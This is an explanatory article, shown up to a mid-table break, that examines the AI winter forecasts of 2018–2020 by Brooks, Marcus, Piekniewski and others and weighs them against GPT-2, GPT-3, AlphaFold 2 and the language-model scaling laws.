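# GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as tests of the AI winter forecasts of 2018–2020

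## AI winters, deep learning and the three systems in brief

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply because the field has not met expectations. Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers and journalists wrote that another winter was coming, or that deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's advances in AI, was slowing down. In the same period, OpenAI released two programs that write text, GPT-2 (February 2019) and GPT-3 (May 2020). DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, produced AlphaFold 2 (November 2020), which predicts the shapes of proteins. These results came close enough in time to the forecasts to serve as a test of them, although what they test depends on what each forecaster meant by "winter".

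### What an AI winter is

The phrase "AI winter" was in circulation by 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed a panel discussion from the main American AI conference of 1984, at which Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case. In it, self-driving vehicles fail to work, a large military research programme collapses, every startup goes under, big companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. McDermott thought this unlikely. Nearly all of these events concern money, and they do not include a halt in discovery.

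Most histories count two AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that no part of the field had delivered the impact once promised, as quoted in *NLP Meets the World* (2025). A US Defense Department study was just as negative, and according to Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), funding and enthusiasm then dropped in both countries. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers derive from interviews with human specialists. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts the investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. But the rules were unreliable on cases at the edge of their scope and expensive to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the special machines that ran them. The second winter was setting in by the end of 1987, when DARPA, the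 Pentagon's research agency, abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle, much as in McDermott's worst case.

Accounts differ on when the winter ended. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) puts the end in 1993 and Senator puts it in the mid-1990s, while the historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), describes a slump of two decades. He measures it by how often English-language texts mention artificial intelligence. By 2010, such mentions were less than a third as frequent as at the peak. The slump was not worldwide even in its worst years, since AI funding and publications rose in South Korea through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

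Haigh doubts that the 1970s AI winter happened. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, cites membership of the AI group within the ACM, a professional society for computing. The group grew from 1,241 people in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the coldest years. A few elite laboratories did suffer, partly because Congress had restricted the Pentagon's research agency to work with a military use, a decision that had little to do with how well AI was doing. But membership measures interest rather than funding, and growing interest did not help a laboratory that had lost its contract. Haigh's account and the conventional one can both be right if "winter" covers several quantities that need not move together.

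Technical progress can also continue when funding falls, and the years after 1987 are the best evidence of this. Grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Yet in 1988 Judea Pearl published a theory of reasoning with probabilities that reshaped the field, in 1996 commercial machines began to read cheques with neural networks, and by the end of the 1990s home computers could take dictation. Some of this work went under other names, such as machine learning or pattern recognition, so techniques now marketed as AI could improve while the term "AI" was out of favour.

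Conversely, funding can grow while research slows, which is roughly what some forecasters believed they were seeing in 2018. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski granted that everything still looked fine on the surface. In a follow-up five months later, *AI winter* (2018), he described hype as a lagging indicator of what was going on underneath. Funding did grow that year. Venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI startups, over 70 percent more than in 2017, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article from the teaching company deeplearning.ai that found little sign of an AI winter.

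A forecast of an AI winter can be a claim about investment, public interest or research, and a new program is much better evidence about some of these than others. GPT-3 is direct evidence about a 2018 claim that deep learning had stopped producing important advances. For a forecast that investors would lose patience, GPT-3 matters only through its effect on investors, and their spending is better evidence.

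### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine of the late 1950s, had 512 adjustable weights in a single layer. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters in several layers. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

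Training sets these numbers automatically. A computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error. This step is called backpropagation, and a 1986 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. Training computation is the total arithmetic this takes. It grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a network ten times larger that trains on ten times the data needs about a hundred times the computation. Scaling means making a model better by increasing parameters, data and computation, and whether it would keep improving models was one of the main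 disputes of 2018.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the piece that came next in the original. Because the correct answers are already in the text, developers can use billions of words from the web without paying anyone to label them. The program writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Some predictions require other skills, because the next word may be the answer to a sum or the French for a word on the previous line. A model that predicts such words reliably has learned some arithmetic or some French.

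GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Many earlier networks processed text one word at a time and compressed everything so far into a summary of fixed size. In a GPT-type transformer, the calculation at each position draws directly on all the earlier positions and gives more weight to the relevant ones, so a pronoun at the end of a paragraph can connect to a name at the start. During training, the calculations for all positions can run in parallel, which suits graphics chips and made much larger models practical.

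Networks had usually been trained for a particular job, such as translation, on thousands of examples of that job. In zero-shot use, the user gives the model an instruction without any examples, and the model continues the text. In few-shot use, the user also includes a handful of worked examples before the new case, such as three English words with their French equivalents, followed by a fourth English word to translate. The model's parameters don't change, because the examples are just part of the text it continues. This is relevant to the forecasts because a long-standing complaint against deep learning, which Piekniewski shared, was that it needed too much data.

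### Why 2018 invited pessimism

The deep learning boom had grown up around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest in which programs had to name what each picture showed. AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012, and error rates fell afterwards. According to VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way*, an edited version of Piekniewski's post, the challenge was effectively solved by 2017, though vision itself was not. Once the best programs score close to the maximum, a benchmark hardly shows further progress, so a field that is still advancing can look much like one that has stalled.

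Self-driving cars were late. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported that Elon Musk of Tesla had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, and that General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a launch in the early 2020s would require the rate of safety-driver interventions to fall by more than 60 percent every year. The rate actually fell by about 20 percent in some years and by less than 10 percent in others. A tenfold reduction takes two and a half years at 60 percent a year and about ten years at 20 percent.

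In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Piekniewski took the investigators' preliminary report to mean that the software had spent seconds trying to identify what was in front of it instead of simply avoiding it. Tesla put off a coast-to-coast autonomous drive that Musk had promised for that summer, and in October it removed the "full self-driving" option from its order page. People at General Motors told Reuters that its self-driving unit, Cruise, was missing its milestones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 lost to human players after most of the restrictions that favoured it were removed. TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?* added the closure of two robot makers, Mayfield Robotics and Rethink Robotics, but concluded that the industry was heading for a "reality check" rather than a winter.

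Driving was a sensible place to look for signs of trouble with deep learning, since car companies had publicly promised results by specific dates. But driving is unusual in that a car must handle nearly every situation correctly, including the rare ones, and a single mistake can kill. A program that drafts text can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, and a biologist can check a predicted protein structure in the laboratory. Trouble with cars was therefore weaker evidence about deep learning as a whole than it seemed in 2018. The success of GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 also cannot show that the pessimists were wrong about cars, since none of these systems drives.

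### The three systems

GPT-2 is a transformer language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained by OpenAI on text from millions of web pages. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but initially released only a much smaller version, citing the risk of misuse. It published the full model that November.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in late May 2020, has much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is mainly about few-shot use, and examines how much a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt improves with size.

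Unlike GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are language models, AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It trained on structures that biologists had already measured. DeepMind entered it in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of such predictions, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November.

### The order of events

The forecasters came from different backgrounds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and the founder of Rethink Robotics, posted a list of predictions with dates on 1 January 2018. He has graded them in public, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* and continuing with the scorecards for 2020 and 2021. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who wrote *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques. Jerome Pesenti, the head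 of AI at Facebook, had the least obvious motive for pessimism. He told *Wired* that the field would soon "hit the wall". Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* reported the remark, and the blog post *AI to Hit the Wall?* (2019) had picked it up by 4 December 2019.

The Economist's report *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (2020) came out two weeks after the GPT-3 paper but, given its length, was probably well under way before the paper appeared. The report's opening article, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* by Tim Cross, described a widespread feeling that AI had failed to deliver. However, the heading of the last article, *Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020), described another AI winter as unlikely.

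Most of the sceptical writing came before GPT-2, when there was no large transformer language model of that kind to consider. Pesenti spoke after the full release of GPT-2 and about six months before GPT-3.

| Date | Forecast, sceptical report or review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | Brooks posts predictions with dates up to 2050 | |
| January 2018 | Marcus sets out ten concerns about deep learning | |
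| 28 May 2018 | Piekniewski forecasts an AI winter | |
| About August 2018 | Popular Science asks whether winter is coming again | |
| 29 October 2018 | Piekniewski reviews the forecast and stands by it | |
| November 2018 | TechTalks expects a "reality check" | |
| 1 January 2019 | Brooks publishes a first scorecard | |
| 14 February 2019 | | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases a small version |
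| 5 November 2019 | | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| By 4 December 2019 | Pesenti tells *Wired* that AI will soon "hit the wall" (Mic) | |
| 1 January 2020 | Brooks publishes a second scorecard | |
| 28 May 2020 | | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | The Economist reports on the limits of AI | |
| 30 November 2020 | | CASP's organisers announce AlphaFold 2's result |
| 1 January 2021 | Brooks publishes a third scorecard | |

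## What the forecasts of 2018 to 2020 claimed

It is easy to remember the sceptical writing of these years as a single prediction that an AI winter was coming. In fact seven statements, from Brooks, Marcus, Piekniewski, François Chollet of Google, Pesenti, the BBC and The Economist, contain five separate claims between them:

- Funding: money for AI and interest in it will fall.
- Slowdown: deep learning research is producing less than it used to.
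- Computation: training with more computation no longer buys much.
- Driving: self-driving cars will fail or arrive late.
- Replacement: AI will need something other than deep learning, or something in addition to it.

Piekniewski was the only one of the seven to make all five claims and the only one to forecast a winter. To score the statements fairly, a reader has to settle what each author claimed before looking at what happened next, because a phrase as loose as "hit the wall" can seem right or wrong afterwards depending on how it is interpreted.

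### Brooks's dated predictions

Pundits rarely face consequences for bad predictions about AI. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) attached dates to his own so that readers could hold him to them. The predictions take two main forms. "No earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before 2030, so it still holds if the event never happens. "By 2030" is wrong if the event has not happened by then. Some predictions have both dates. The predictions run to 1 January 2050, when Brooks would be 95, and he wrote "not in my lifetime" for anything he did not expect before then.

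His predictions about AI and machine learning were as follows.

| Event | No earlier than | By |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | | 2017 (already happening) |
| The technical press reports limits of deep learning, and of trial-and-error learning in games | | 2018 |
| Popular newspapers and magazines run stories that the deep learning era has ended | | 2020 |
| Venture investors realise that "X + Deep Learning" is not enough for a return | 2021 | |
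| The field agrees on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 | 2027 |
| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's laws to measure progress | 2022 | |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | 2040 |
| A robot finds its way around almost any American home | 2026 (laboratory), 2030 (expensive product), 2035 (affordable product) | |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | |
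| A robot carries a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 (laboratory), 2028 (in use) | |
| A conversational program keeps track of long-term context and does not easily slip into repeated patterns | 2023 (laboratory), 2025 (in use; Brooks did not label this date) | |
| An AI system has a continuous existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | |
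| A robot has a real idea of its own existence, or understands humans as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | |

Brooks's three earliest predictions are about what people will say. Articles announcing the end of deep learning would make him right even if the articles were mistaken, so their appearance is not evidence that the technique had reached a limit. A language model could most easily disprove his prediction about conversation. If GPT-3 could hold a long conversation without losing track or repeating itself, it arrived three years sooner than his prediction allowed.

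The "next big thing" is harder to score. Brooks expected it to be something that researchers were already working on and had written papers about. The transformer, published about six months before his forecast, fits that description, but it is a form of deep learning, and he did not specify whether a new design of deep network would count.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Facebook, raised a related objection in the comments under the post. He agreed with almost everything, provided that "supervised learning" replaced "deep learning" throughout. Supervised learning is training on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with the object's name. Brooks replied that the techniques of the previous five years were "here to stay", but that the bubble of hype around them would burst and a new one would form around something different within a few years.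 He was forecasting that money and students would move to another technique within AI, without leaving the field. LeCun's wording affects the scoring because GPT-2 and GPT-3 are deep networks that learn from unlabelled text, so they count as evidence for a move beyond supervised learning but against a move beyond deep learning.

On self-driving cars, Brooks expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2022, even with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and hours. He expected no service that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere before 2032. He counted only sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. He based his forecasts less on neural networks than on how slowly people adopt new technology. For example, engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses, yet at the end of 2017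 it carried between 2 and about 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type. A striking laboratory result does not contradict this kind of forecast, since Brooks expected laboratory results to come long before products. He maintained his prediction tables for eight years and retired them in 2026, as he explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

### Marcus's ten limits

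Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits, including that deep networks needed too much data, coped badly with small changes to a task, had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and could not tell causes from correlations. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the technology of 2017. His forecast, which he inferred from these limits, was that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems.

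Marcus traced many of the limits to a weakness he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in that position. They handled new even numbers well but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15, for example. Adding units or layers did not help. He concluded that neural networks can fill in between their training examples but cannot go beyond them, and he cited newer evidence of the same kind. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the passages of a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent.

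The experiment proves more about small models with a gap in their training data than about large models. Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique. If so, the dispute over scaling is partly about how much of what people ask of a program falls within the range of a very large but finite set of examples, which no argument from 1997 could settle.

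Marcus also considered a proposal from LeCun and others to train networks without labels, by having them predict, for example, the next frame of a video. He thought this useful but saw no reason why it would overcome the ten limits, because such systems would still need large amounts of data and would still lack explicit variables. A language model learns from text in a similar way, so it belongs to the approach Marcus doubted, and its successes cannot be credited to the ingredient he said was missing.

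That ingredient was symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as algebra does with *x*. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus denied wanting to replace deep learning, which he had used at his own company. He expected the two techniques to coexist, with deep networks doing much of the perception and symbols playing a vital part in abstract reasoning.

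Marcus is the hardest author here to classify because he criticized the method but also wrote about a winter. He called another winter one of the biggest risks of overselling AI. If driverless cars disappointed too, he wrote, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". Because he wrote only that this "could" happen, continued growth would not make the claim false even after the cars had disappointed. His greatest fear was that researchers would get stuck improving a limited method because it gave easy results. That could happen in a boom as well as in a winter, and perhaps more easily, since plentiful money removes one reason to change direction. It seems fairest to score Marcus on the ten limits and the need for other techniques, but not on the winter.

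### Piekniewski's argument for a winter

Piekniewski began by saying that well-known promoters of deep learning had gone quieter. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu. Ng averaged 0.80 tweets a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in the first months of 2018. LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and other prominent figures were meeting officials in Canada and France. Piekniewski took these as signs that they were seeking government grants as their corporate employers lost interest.

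This is weak evidence. Ng had also tweeted little in 2015 (0.32 times a day), when the boom was well under way. Piekniewski himself wrote a few months later that Ng was busy building many startups, which could explain why he tweeted less and doesn't suggest fading interest in AI.

Piekniewski also criticized the research itself. He wrote that papers had become less "revolutionary" and more "evolutionary", and that DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Even AlphaGo Zero had not impressed him much, because it took so much computation and the method applied only to games. But DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero only seven months earlier. A laboratory that produced one such result a year would often go that long without another, so the gap is poor evidence of a slowdown. His remark about games is bolder,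 because a single success by DeepMind outside games would count against it.

Piekniewski based the claim about computation on a chart from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a study of the computation used to train well-known systems. OpenAI found that the largest amounts had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, and wrote that more computation seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas. Piekniewski thought the chart indicated "the exact opposite". If there were now models a thousand times larger than AlexNet, he asked, were they a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred? He thought performance in image classification had levelled off by the time researchers were using a hundred times AlexNet's computation.

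Readers can check the multiples using OpenAI's estimates, which are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three.

| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 0.005–0.006 | 1 |
| Original transformer | Translation | 0.089 | about 16 |
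| VGG | Images | 0.10–0.12 | about 20 |
| ResNet | Images | 0.12 | about 20 |
| Xception | Images | 5.0 | about 900 |
| Neural machine translation, production version | Translation | 79 | about 14,000 |

If anything, Piekniewski understated his case on images. Xception used about 900 times as much computation as AlexNet and, as he pointed out, only slightly beat its rivals. But OpenAI's chart shows only computation, and he used ImageNet to measure performance. He regarded ImageNet as effectively solved, so extra computation could hardly raise the score there, even if it helped elsewhere. Translation still had room to improve, and he admitted that Google's service had "gotten arguably better", although he still thought it bad.

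The transformer also appears in OpenAI's study, in an appendix on important results that had needed only modest computation. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would test Piekniewski's claim, were vastly larger models based on the transformer, so the study he argued from already included their basic design.

He also attached a condition to his conclusion, writing that extra computation helps little without about ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games supply data on that scale. Most advocates of scaling would accept that computation needs data to go with it. His claim about games is more vulnerable, because a model that keeps improving as it trains on more web text would contradict it. That result would still be consistent with the rest of what he wrote.

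Piekniewski thought self-driving cars were by far the biggest blow. Nvidia had promoted a design in which one network turns camera images straight into driving commands, and California's records for 2017 showed that its test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over. He argued that because an image contains a huge number of values and a driving command only a few, each example gives the network little guidance, so it learns patterns that fit by accident. He wanted networks to learn by predicting everything they would perceive next, along with the action to take. Language models also learn by predicting their input, although that input is text. Their success gives some support to his proposal, but it fits poorly with what he wrote about computation.

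Nine days later, in *AI winter addendum*, Piekniewski (2018) explained how this could lead to a fall in funding. He argued that a winter comes when returns fall short of what investors expect, regardless of how much AI currently earns. Investors had focused on autonomous vehicles, the application he thought least likely to work. He predicted that every death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. He presumably did not mean this literally, since ten deaths would leave about one in a thousand. His order of events is more useful. Seed financing, the money for the youngest startups, dries up first, long before the winter becomes official, so it could have served as an early test of his forecast.

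Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point, though no one can predict when. He was "fairly positive" that a winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later".

Piekniewski predicted that deep learning would not cope with driving, so self-driving cars would fail, investors would lose money, and funding for all of AI would collapse as a result. The last step could be wrong even if the others were right, for instance if investors disappointed by cars funded another use of AI. Piekniewski gave reasons to expect trouble with cars, but much less reason to think that investors would then abandon the whole field.

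### Chollet, Pesenti and the press

In December 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, said that the areas deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. Marcus opened his paper with this remark. In an October 2018 tweet that Piekniewski reproduced, Chollet wrote that around a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that the rate of progress as he saw it was "the slowest in 5 years". He added that it was time for something new.

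Chollet's tweet is a judgement about the five years up to October 2018. It contains no measure of progress and nothing about funding. Because GPT-2 appeared four months later, it can count only against the natural inference that progress would stay slow, not against his judgement of those five years.

Jerome Pesenti worried about the cost of computation. "We still see gains with increase of compute," he said in July 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019). But he thought the largest experiments were already reaching the limit of what companies like Facebook and Google could afford, and that nobody could keep multiplying computation by ten every year. He expected progress from computation to continue more slowly, and wanted better software and hardware to compensate. VentureBeat cited Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, as an example of a system that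 depends less on computation. It could take on world-class players after training that cost about $150 in cloud computing.

The arithmetic supports Pesenti's argument about cost. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Starting from $5 million, a cost that grew tenfold a year would pass a trillion dollars in a little over five years, or somewhat later if chips became cheaper. OpenAI also accepted that cost would eventually stop the growth, though it thought the growth might last for several more years. Pesenti and Piekniewski had different reasons for doubting that scaling could continue. Pesenti thought more computation still worked but was becoming too expensive, whereas Piekniewski thought it had mostly stopped working.

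Later in 2019, Pesenti was blunter, telling *Wired* that companies could not rely only on larger networks, more data and more computation to keep AI advancing. "At some point we're going to hit the wall," he said, adding that in many ways they already had. The software architect Brendan Dixon repeated the quotation in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*, taking it from a *Wired* report on that year's NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference. In light of the July interview, the wall is probably one of cost, but the remark alone could refer to any limit, including one that more money would not overcome.

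In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers* asked whether AI was on the cusp of a winter. No researcher in the article forecast one. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". Edward Grefenstette of Facebook acknowledged that more data and computation had brought impressive advances but thought this approach would not work for every problem. Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind disagreed with the pessimism and expected the next decade to bring more general systems. Several of the doubts concerned artificial general intelligence, which had seemed closer to some people in 2014 than it did in 2020. Funding for nearer goals could hold steady even if researchers lost confidence in that one. The article listed driving among the complex tasks that machines had already mastered.

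The Economist's report that June was harsher about the technology. Cross wrote that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all", and that chatbots and similar systems produced a shallow appearance of understanding that would limit their usefulness. He thought such weaknesses put fundamental limits on AI unless there was another breakthrough. His claim about language is one of the few in this literature that could be tested almost at once, using GPT-3.

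Even so, Cross thought a full winter unlikely, because companies had already put AI to use widely and a technology that billions of people use every day has some protection against a collapse. Piekniewski thought AI's present usefulness was irrelevant, because investors who have paid for a revolution will be disappointed by a merely useful product. There is some historical support for his view, since companies were using expert systems in the 1980s and the second winter came anyway. But those systems were expensive to maintain, and it matters a good deal whether a product can pay for itself once investors stop subsidising it.

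### Who made which claim

| Author | Funding | Slowdown | Computation | Driving | Replacement | Forecast a winter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Hype will leave deep learning for another technique | No | No | Yes, late | Yes, between 2023 and 2027 | No |
| Marcus | Only as a risk | Possibly ("may well be approaching a wall") | Partly: larger networks still fail outside their training data | Only as a possibility | Yes, symbols alongside deep learning | No, a critic of the method |
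| Piekniewski | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless data grow as well | Yes | Yes, a new paradigm | Yes |
| Chollet | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, unspecified | No, a critic of the method |
| Pesenti | No | Yes, as growth in computation slows | Still helps, but too expensive to keep up | No | Partly, more efficient methods | No |
| BBC | Hype may cool | Yes, "plateau" | Partly, not for every problem | No | Yes, according to some researchers | No, asked the question |
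| Cross | Enthusiasm is cooling | Partly | Partly, expensive | Yes, perhaps never | Yes, "another breakthrough" | No, thought it unlikely |

Nearly every author in the table claimed, in some form, that deep learning would need to be supplemented with something else. The rarest claim is that funding would fall sharply, although such a fall is the main thing that defines an AI winter.

### What the three systems can test

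GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are products of research, so they bear most directly on the claim that research was slowing. How much they count against that claim depends on how it was worded. One outstanding result is enough to answer a complaint that nothing outstanding has appeared lately, but not a complaint about the average pace of a field with thousands of researchers, most of whom had no part in the three systems.

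The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is the most useful test of the claim about computation, because the two models differ mainly in size. If the larger model does much better on tests that have room for improvement, then more computation still improves performance when there is enough text to train on. That result would count against Piekniewski's view and match what Pesenti expected. AlphaFold 2 is more relevant to Piekniewski's complaint that DeepMind's methods worked only in games.

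GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 can only partly test the claim that AI needs something besides deep learning. If a critic says that deep networks cannot do a particular task, a network that does it is evidence against the critic. But none of the three systems is an artificial general intelligence, so they cannot settle whether deep learning alone would ever lead to one. They also cannot show that a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods would have done worse, because nobody built one on the same scale for comparison.

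The claims about funding and driving need other evidence, namely records of investment and of whether robotaxi businesses operate in a given city. OpenAI found that earlier AI winters had little effect on how much computation researchers used to train their systems. This is another reason not to infer the state of funding from how well the models perform, or the reverse.

In Mind Matters, Dixon treated the success of one claim as success for the whole set. He recalled forecasting a winter a year earlier and wrote that it was "nice to be right once in a while". His evidence was Pesenti's remark about the wall and comments by speakers at NeurIPS about what deep learning could not do. All of it concerned the limits of the method or slower progress with self-driving taxis, and none of it concerned a fall in funding.

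If one of the five claims comes true, that is little evidence for the others. Suppose each claim has an even chance and they are unconnected. The chance that all five are true is 1 in 32. Once one comes true, that chance rises to 1 in 16, but each of the other four is still as likely to be false as true. The claims are somewhat connected, because failures of self-driving cars could frighten investors away from AI. But the connection was evidently not strong in 2018, when the cars fell behind schedule and venture funding for AI startups grew by more than 70 percent.

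If GPT-3 showed that larger models were still improving, it would refute one of Piekniewski's premises, but investors in self-driving cars could still lose their money and become frightened. Delays to the cars would not show whether Brooks or Piekniewski was right, because both expected them. Brooks thought excitement would then move to another AI technique, while Piekniewski thought investors would withdraw their money from AI, so their forecasts have to be tested against what investors did next.

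## GPT-2 and GPT-3 as tests of the claim that scaling had stopped paying

Piekniewski based his 2018 claim about computation mostly on image classification, where the standard test left little room for improvement. Language tasks left plenty of room, because programs of the time were poor at answering general questions and summarising articles. If larger models could do better, their scores would show it. OpenAI came close to testing this properly between February 2019 and May 2020, when it published two language models of nearly the same design, one more than a hundred times the size of the other.

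### GPT-2

Alec Radford and five colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They tested whether a network trained only to predict text would also learn other tasks. They needed a lot of varied and fairly well-written text, so they collected web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three "karma", a score based on readers' votes. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText. They removed Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it, and a model that had already read the test passages would have been hard to judge.

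Radford's team did not train the model further for any of the tests. To get a summary, they gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online put before a summary. To get a French translation, they typed several English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. They called all the tests zero-shot, although the translation prompt would count as few-shot under the definitions OpenAI adopted a year later.

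GPT-2's results were uneven. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported record scores on many language-modelling benchmarks, and the GPT-2 paper put the number at seven out of eight. These benchmarks measure how well a model predicts text from a particular source, and GPT-2 had not trained on any of them. The exception was a collection whose compilers had shuffled the sentences, leaving the model no context from beyond the current sentence. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on the test's roughly 127,000 examples.

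GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with summaries written by people, barely better than the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, it correctly answered 4.1 percent of the questions without a passage to consult.

GPT-2 was clearly short of capacity, although a sceptic could reasonably have taken these two scores as a sign that the method was near its limit. It came in four versions, from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and the largest answered about five times as many of the Natural Questions correctly as the smallest, though still only a small share. The largest version was also still underfitting WebText, meaning that it had not yet learned all it could from its training text.

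Few people outside OpenAI could check any of this at first. The company released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November. According to *AI update, late 2019* (Piekniewski, 2019), Aaron Gokaslan had replicated the full model and published the copy by November. So for much of 2019, the best evidence about scaling in language was scores that OpenAI had measured on its own model.

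### A formula for the returns to size

In January 2020 ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, measured how the performance of language models varied with their size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from an enlarged version of WebText.

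Each model was judged by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0 if the probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The model's loss on a long text is the average over that text. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

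When data and training time were plentiful, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* like this:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The large constant depends on how a program cuts text into tokens, and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5 percent whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion.

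GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 117. Since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, the formula predicts that GPT-3's loss will be about 30 percent lower than GPT-2's.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Predicted perplexity | Loss compared with 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10.0 | |
| 13 billion | 1.96 | 7.1 | 15% lower |
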